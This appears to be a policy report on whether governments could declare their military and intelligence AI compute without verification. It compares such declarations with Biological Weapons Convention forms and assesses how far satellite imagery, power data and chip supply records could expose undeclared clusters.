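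Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Even a written promise would be about how armed forces use AI. Compute declarations would do little to support it, because a count of chips could not show whether an officer had approved a strike.

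Britain has proposed a "Manchester Compact", which it hopes to pursue while it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, but does not mention compute. The section on disclosure would be the natural place to add it. The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and India, but not Iran, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan. A government that did not want to discuss its military clusters could also reasonably say that the compact was about something else.

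### A model compute form

A compute form could follow the order of the biodefence form (Form A, Part 2), from a yes-or-no question to a sheet for each site, and still fit on a single page.

The threshold for a site sheet should be an absolute number, because the biodefence form's "substantial proportion" would allow governments to leave out large clusters. For example, if an intelligence agency had reserved 5,000 of the 100,000 chips in a commercial data centre, a government could leave them out because they are only 5% of the site. The model form requires a sheet for any site where military or intelligence agencies own at least 1,000 H100-equivalents, or have reserved that many for three months or longer. That many chips would cost about $30 million at 2025 prices. Smaller holdings count only towards the national total.

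A threshold of 1,000 chips is a compromise. Scher and colleagues think outsiders could probably find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. At a threshold of 10,000, states would mostly declare sites that other governments already know about, while at 100 they would have to complete a sheet for many minor computer rooms.

The third column of the table is a guess at how a cautious defence ministry would respond.

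| Field on the biodefence form | Field on the compute form | Likely answer | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a national programme, at home or under the state's control abroad? | Do military or intelligence agencies own or reserve AI compute, at home or abroad? | Yes | Rivals already assume it |
| Aims and main lines of research | General purposes, such as logistics or intelligence analysis | Yes, in vague terms | Broad categories reveal little |
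| Total funding and its sources | Yearly spending on AI compute | In part | Intelligence budgets are often secret |
| Contractors and their share of the money | Share of compute rented from companies, and their names | Share only | Names would help spies and hackers |
| Diagram of who reports to whom | Agencies that control the compute | In part | Some agencies would not want to appear |
| No equivalent | National total in H100-equivalents | As a range | Exact totals would show the pace of a build-up |
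| Name and location of each facility | Name and location of each site | **Refuse** for secret sites | Sabotage, spying and attack |
| Floor area at each biosafety level | Type and number of chips, and the largest linked cluster | **Refuse**, or give a range | Shows how large a model the site could train |
| Military, civilian and contract staff | The same | Yes | Says little about capability |
| Publication policy and list of papers | The same | Yes | The papers are already public |
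| Types of microbes and description of the work | Main workloads, and the share of time spent on training | **Refuse** | Could reveal targets, methods and weaknesses |
| Outdoor studies of aerosols | Any training run above an agreed size in the past year | **Refuse** | Could announce a new capability |

The question about outdoor aerosols, in the last row, concerns work that other states would find especially worrying. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably a very large training run. States would declare only whether one took place, not what the model could do. Even so, a ministry that had just trained an unusually powerful model would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

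Nearly every large military will have some AI chips, so the compute form has to include quantities, which the biodefence sheet omits. But the number of chips at each site is one of the first things a ministry would want to withhold.

A ministry might be more willing to fill in some fields if the form offered alternatives. It could give a site's region instead of its address, or a range such as 10,000 to 50,000 chips instead of an exact count. Two rivals could also exchange full declarations privately, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their missile sites, and file a shorter version for everyone else. The ministry would still need the cooperation of the intelligence agencies, which may not report to it and may not tell it about all the compute they own.

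Scher and Thiergart describe cryptographic escrow, which could help with the most sensitive fields. A state would complete the whole form, encrypt each site's entry separately and give the encrypted entries to the other states, which could not read them. If a rival asked about a particular building two years later, the state could unlock that one entry and show that it had declared the site at the time. The state could not change an entry after handing it over without the others noticing.

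Escrow would not show that an entry was true or reveal a site that the state had never entered. The number of encrypted entries would also disclose how many sites there were, unless the state added blank entries. But escrow would separate recording a site from revealing it, and a defence ministry might agree to the first even if it was not ready for the second.

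## Does the biodefence experience carry over to AI compute?

The BWC's record suggests a simple argument against asking governments to declare their military AI compute without checks:

1. Biodefence declarations are weak evidence because they are voluntary and nobody checks them.
2. National-security compute is at least as sensitive as biodefence research.
3. Voluntary, unchecked declarations of compute would therefore be weak evidence too.

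The conclusion seems right about how armed forces use their chips, but too pessimistic about whether outsiders could detect a large military data centre. A large data centre is much easier to see than a flask of bacteria, so a government that left one out of its declaration would run a greater risk of being found out.

### Lessons that others have drawn

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared the BWC with four other arrangements, including nuclear inspections and the Chemical Weapons Convention. It blamed the failure to detect the Soviet programme on the BWC's lack of verification and reliance on self-reporting, and concluded that AI agreements would need robust ways to detect cheating. Its brief study of the BWC does not consider whether workload, an unclear duty to declare or a lack of readers also weakened the yearly exchange of declarations. Each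 of those problems would need a different remedy.

Wasil and colleagues' study of Iran complicates the lesson. The IAEA could inspect Iran, but an Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002. The inspectors then investigated and found Iran in breach of its obligations, which nobody could have done under the BWC. Inspection helped more to settle a suspicion than to raise one. Wasil and colleagues do not make this point, but it suggests that AI agreements would need outside sources of information as well as inspectors.

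More recent work is divided. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 arms control agreements by how much oversight they provide and found that nearly 40% provide none. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The essay warns that military AI could follow "the BWC path", where states sign treaties and report voluntarily but verify nothing. It is mainly about autonomous weapons and came out of a two-day research event, so its counts are more useful than its warning.

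*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* is more favourable to unverified measures. It argues that it may be too early for AI arms control because countries are still working out what they want from military AI. It proposes that the leading AI countries adopt confidence-building measures in the meantime, with the Cold War rather than the BWC as the model.

None of these works compares the biodefence forms with compute declarations in any detail, so the comparison below is mostly inference from the two records.

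### Which weaknesses would return?

Critics complain that many states do not file BWC returns and that the returns that are filed prove little. The voluntary status of the exchange explains little of either problem. Filing has grown steadily since 2020 although the commitment has not changed, and the United States and Russia have filed every year without a legal duty to do so. A legal duty would not have made the Soviet Union file honest returns, since it was already breaking a binding treaty.

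Workload probably best explains the missing returns from small states, but it would matter much less for compute. Few small states have military clusters, which belong mostly to states with large defence ministries. Those states would have difficulty finding out what they own. Pentagon budget documents quoted by DefenseScoop describe a move away from "funding scattered clusters" of chips towards a more organised system, which suggests that even the Pentagon may not have had a complete list.

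If diplomats copied the BWC's wording, such as "are to implement" and the undefined "substantial proportion", declarations of AI compute could easily leave states' duties unclear too. Better drafting would fix that with little effort and help honest officials fill in the form, but it would not stop anyone from lying.

Most BWC returns attract little interest because they describe laws, vaccine plants and civilian laboratories in countries that few other governments suspect of anything. American and Chinese analysts, by contrast, would study each other's declared chip counts closely. But those analysts might keep their conclusions to themselves, so other states could still need someone to read the declarations for them.

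The lack of checks is the weakness most likely to carry over. Russia and South Africa filed misleading accounts of their past programmes, and nothing in the CBM system exposed them. But this weakness comes partly from biology. States are reluctant to admit outsiders to their biodefence laboratories because, as the Georgetown Security Studies Review explains, the work is often indistinguishable from legitimate research and a laboratory can clean up the evidence. A more accurate first step of the argument would be that biodefence declarations are weak because outsiders can rarely test them. Whether compute declarations would be as weak then depends on how well outsiders could test them.

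### A laboratory and a data centre compared

The last column of the table gives this report's judgement, rather than a published finding, on whether each feature would make an unchecked compute declaration stronger or weaker evidence than a biodefence return.

| Feature | Biodefence laboratory | AI compute | Compute declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible size | Often an ordinary building | Distinctive cooling equipment above about 10,000 H100-equivalents | Stronger for large sites |
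| Power demand | Rarely distinctive | About 10 megawatts, day and night, for 10,000 H100-equivalents | Slightly stronger |
| Supply | One vial can grow into a large batch | A few companies make nearly all the leading chips | Stronger |
| States that matter | Any with competent microbiologists | The United States, China and a few others | Stronger |
| Speed of change | Munich's floor area stayed the same for five years | The power of the largest site doubles every ten months | Weaker |
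| Military value of the exact figure | Floor area and staff numbers reveal little | Chip numbers show what an agency can train or run | Weaker |

Small computing sites are harder to spot than large ones. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit into a 12-metre container. Power records can narrow the search only if the electricity company cooperates, which it is unlikely to do for a foreign government. A steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine.

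The clearest difference from biology is that AI chips depend on a few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten use production figures to estimate how many chips a state could be hiding. They think roughly a million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips made so far might remain unaccounted for after a thorough search. Nobody could make a similar estimate for anthrax bacteria. The limit on hidden chips is still loose, because a million chips would fill several very large secret sites. Sales records also show only who bought a chip, not who uses it.

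The small number of important states also helps. Scher and Thiergart point out that concentrating compute, for example through export controls, reduces the number of governments whose participation is essential. Yi, Nie and colleagues estimated that American companies operate 48%, weighted by investment, of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. An exchange between Washington and Beijing alone could therefore cover much of the compute that matters, whereas a BWC with two members would be of little use. But the exchange would be nearly worthless if either of them refused to take part.

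A yearly form would be far too slow for AI compute. On the BWC's timetable, a military cluster that started work in January 2026 would first appear in a declaration in April 2027. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, the record would nearly triple in those 15 months. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre took about four months. A state could build a cluster, train a model on it and start using the model before any declaration was due. An exchange would need updates every few months, and preferably a notice when construction begins.

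### How sensitive is the number?

The claim that compute is at least as sensitive as biodefence is only partly true, since the Pentagon publishes a good deal about its compute. According to FedScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion for a new AI Arsenal*, the department requested $29.5 billion for fiscal year 2027 to buy AI supercomputers and modernise the supporting infrastructure. The budget documents also mention hardened data centres at several sites, approved for highly classified work.

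A rival could use that budget to roughly estimate computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the typical cost of an AI data centre at $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, so the request would pay for at most about one gigawatt. The true figure is probably lower, because hardened buildings cost more and some of the money is for other things.

Officials also sometimes disclose how much they use their systems. DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation* reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said one type of AI work during the Iran war had processed 894 million tokens (the small pieces of text that language models read and write) a day. Stanley was making the case for more chips, so the disclosure was also selective. A government may publish a figure to get funding but refuse to give it to a rival.

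The intelligence agencies are much more guarded. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a republished New York Times article, describes a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips. Officials told the Times that a shortage had kept the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and others from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. The White House refused to discuss the shortage.

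That refusal is easy to understand, because a rival could have used an exact count of an agency's newest chips to work out which models the agency could not yet run, and used updates to see when it could. The figures on a biodefence sheet rarely reveal a weakness so directly. The rough national scale of military compute is probably less sensitive than a secret biodefence project, but an intelligence agency's exact holdings may be more sensitive.

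### Compliance with what?

BWC declarations matter because the treaty bans biological weapons. If a state leaves a military laboratory out of its declaration, other governments have some reason to wonder whether the laboratory does banned work. No treaty bans or limits military compute, so an undeclared cluster would be evidence of secrecy but not of rule-breaking.

"Compliance" could mean at least three things: that a state's declaration is accurate, that the state stays below an agreed number of chips, or that it avoids some activity, such as training a model above an agreed size. A purely voluntary exchange would begin with accuracy, the easiest meaning to agree on. An agreed limit might still fail to reduce the danger it was meant to reduce, and Baker and colleagues warn that checking whether a state has followed a technical rule would not reveal this.

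States should find it easier to be honest about military AI compute because it isn't banned. A state with 60,000 military AI chips can say so without admitting to anything illegal, whereas a state with a biological weapons programme has to confess, lie or stay silent. The lack of a ban also makes declarations less informative, because there would be no violators to identify. Declarations could still answer narrower questions, such as whether a large new building is part of a known programme or the start of something much bigger.

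The Vienna Document, under which European states exchange information about their armed forces, may be a closer precedent in this respect. Tanks are legal, and states declare them so that their neighbours are not taken by surprise. But the document also allows inspections, so it offers little support for an exchange without checks.

### An undeclared 100-megawatt cluster

Suppose a state lists its military data centres but leaves out one that draws 100 megawatts. Epoch AI's method gives a rough estimate of how many chips the site could hold. Some of the power goes to cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI assumes that a site's peak power is 1.2 times what its computing equipment needs if a large cloud company runs it, and 1.4 times otherwise. That leaves 71 to 83 megawatts for computing.

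Including its share of the server and network, each chip needs about 1.74 times its rated power. The most powerful version of Nvidia's Blackwell, the chip the American agencies were short of, is rated at about 1.2 kilowatts, so each one needs about 2.1 kilowatts. The site could therefore run about 34,000 to 40,000 of them. A Blackwell does roughly 2.5 times the work of an H100, so the cluster would be equivalent to between 85,000 and 100,000 H100s. The cluster would cost about $3 billion.

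The result depends heavily on which chips the site uses. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) entry estimates that a data centre in Nebraska, with a mixture of older and newer Google chips, has the capacity of 199,000 H100s and uses 237 megawatts of electricity for computing. At that ratio, the undeclared site would have the capacity of only 60,000 to 70,000 H100s. An outsider who measured the site's electricity use perfectly could still be wrong about its computing capacity by a third.

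If the state built the site openly, commercial satellites would probably show it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows the construction of a site of exactly this size at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. In April 2025 the company building it announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed that the foundations were still unfinished, and the structures seem to have neared completion only in August. Satellite imagery was therefore a successful check on an unverified declaration, although a company made that declaration, not a state.

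Analysts can also estimate a finished site's power by counting the fans on its cooling equipment. Epoch AI expects such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. It also looks for backup generators and an electrical substation, since a warehouse or factory is unlikely to have both of these as well as the cooling equipment.

Finding an undeclared site is harder than measuring a known one. The first image of the Ajman site, from May 2024, showed little more than fenced yards and storage units, and the Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. But public coverage of data centres is improving quickly. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten had put its coverage at 15% of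 leading chips in July. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, where companies publish more and local governments put building permits online. A military site in China would leave fewer public traces.

A government that wanted to hide the cluster could copy the design of Amazon's standard data centres, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling equipment outside, although Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power. It could also put the cluster beside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The 100-megawatt cluster is close to that upper end.

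Outsiders could not tell a data centre's purpose from the building, and even a location on a military base would prove little. Wilkins (2026), in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*, reports that the US Army is offering land at nine bases for commercial data centres, preferably with their own power plants. A satellite analyst who sees a large data centre on an Army base could soon be looking at one that serves ordinary businesses.

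The state might also not need to build anything. American agencies run their classified AI models mainly on Amazon's cloud, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Konkel (2026) reports in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* that Amazon has offered American intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits. If an agency reserved 40,000 chips across several commercial data centres, the buildings would look the same as before.

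Public data on who uses AI compute are particularly poor. Epoch AI says it often does not know who uses a data centre or how much of it they use. It labels even Google DeepMind's use of Google's own site in Omaha "speculative". Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates compute use for five large AI developers, but not for armed forces or intelligence agencies.

Classified work is sometimes easier to locate than other rented compute, because it may need its own buildings. The American classified cloud runs in physically separate data centres with stricter security, and companies cannot quickly convert ordinary data centres for classified work. But an outsider would still have to find out which buildings these were.

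Outsiders would therefore be fairly likely to discover the undeclared cluster if the state had built it in the open, and much less likely if the state had disguised it. If the state had rented it, they would probably need a leaked contract, a whistleblower or a spy to find it.

### Three possible policies

Governments could refuse to rely on unverified declarations. The Soviet declarations are the best argument for refusing. That argument is strongest when a government is deciding whether to join an agreement that limits its own AI, because a single hidden cluster could defeat the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten write that if nobody can find hidden sites, the agreement covers "only the compute that actors choose to show".

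The main objection is that governments may wait a long time for something better. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model among the technical checks that are not ready. The political outlook is no more encouraging, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Scher and Thiergart reply that physical access can often replace missing technology, since inspectors could begin counting chips immediately. That is true, but they assume strong political will, which governments currently lack.

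The refusal makes most sense as a narrow rule that a government should not give up a military capability because a rival has submitted a declaration. The government can still use the declaration to decide where to look and what to ask.

States could also start with voluntary declarations and build on them. They might accept this small first step even if they would reject inspectors, and their officials would learn how to count chips and whom to call about a discrepancy. Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical path that begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. The BWC offers some support for this approach, since its members added the biodefence form five years after they agreed on the first measures.

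But the main objection also comes from the BWC, whose members have exchanged declaration forms since 1987 and still have no verification. There is no good evidence that the forms caused the delay, because the proposed verification protocol failed for other reasons. But they may have made the lack of verification easier to accept, by giving governments something to cite as progress.

Wan and colleagues suggest a way to avoid such a stalemate. In 2007 a group of states tired of consensus talks on cluster munitions began separate negotiations with a two-year deadline, majority voting and a role for campaigners. They produced a treaty that 111 states have signed, but the United States, Russia and China have not. Such absences would be a much greater problem for compute, because a coalition without the United States and China would leave out most of the chips that matter.

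The deadline would be easier to copy than the coalition. The United States and China could agree to end their exchange after three years unless they had added a way to check large sites. This would stop a weak system from continuing indefinitely, but they might lose the exchange, and a government that disliked checks could wait for it to expire. Three years may still be a reasonable risk, since the information in a compute declaration goes out of date quickly.

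The least demanding policy would be to declare only national totals and have intelligence agencies check them. A total reveals no locations, and the United States already publishes enough about the Pentagon's spending for others to make a rough guess at the total. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence as one of six possible layers of verification, and say its advantages are that it has precedents and may not need the other side's permission. Intelligence also has a respectable record with the BWC, as the early American accusation against the Soviet Union shows.

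A declared total of compute is one of the hardest things for an intelligence agency to check. A photograph of an undeclared data centre can show that a list of sites is incomplete, but it is rarely enough to disprove a total. If a state declared that it had between 500,000 and a million H100-equivalents, it could leave out a 100-megawatt cluster and still be within that range. Few countries have the satellites and spies to look for an undeclared cluster, and those that do may be unable to publish their evidence. Other countries would then have to decide whom to believe, as they do with American claims about China's past biological programme.

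A better version would add a list of all military sites above about 10 megawatts. The list could be confidential and shared only among the participating states. It would reveal few secrets, because satellites can usually detect sites of that size unless the owner has disguised them, and it would give analysts specific claims to test. It would not cover rented chips, so states would have to declare those separately, and for now their rivals would have almost no way to check those declarations.
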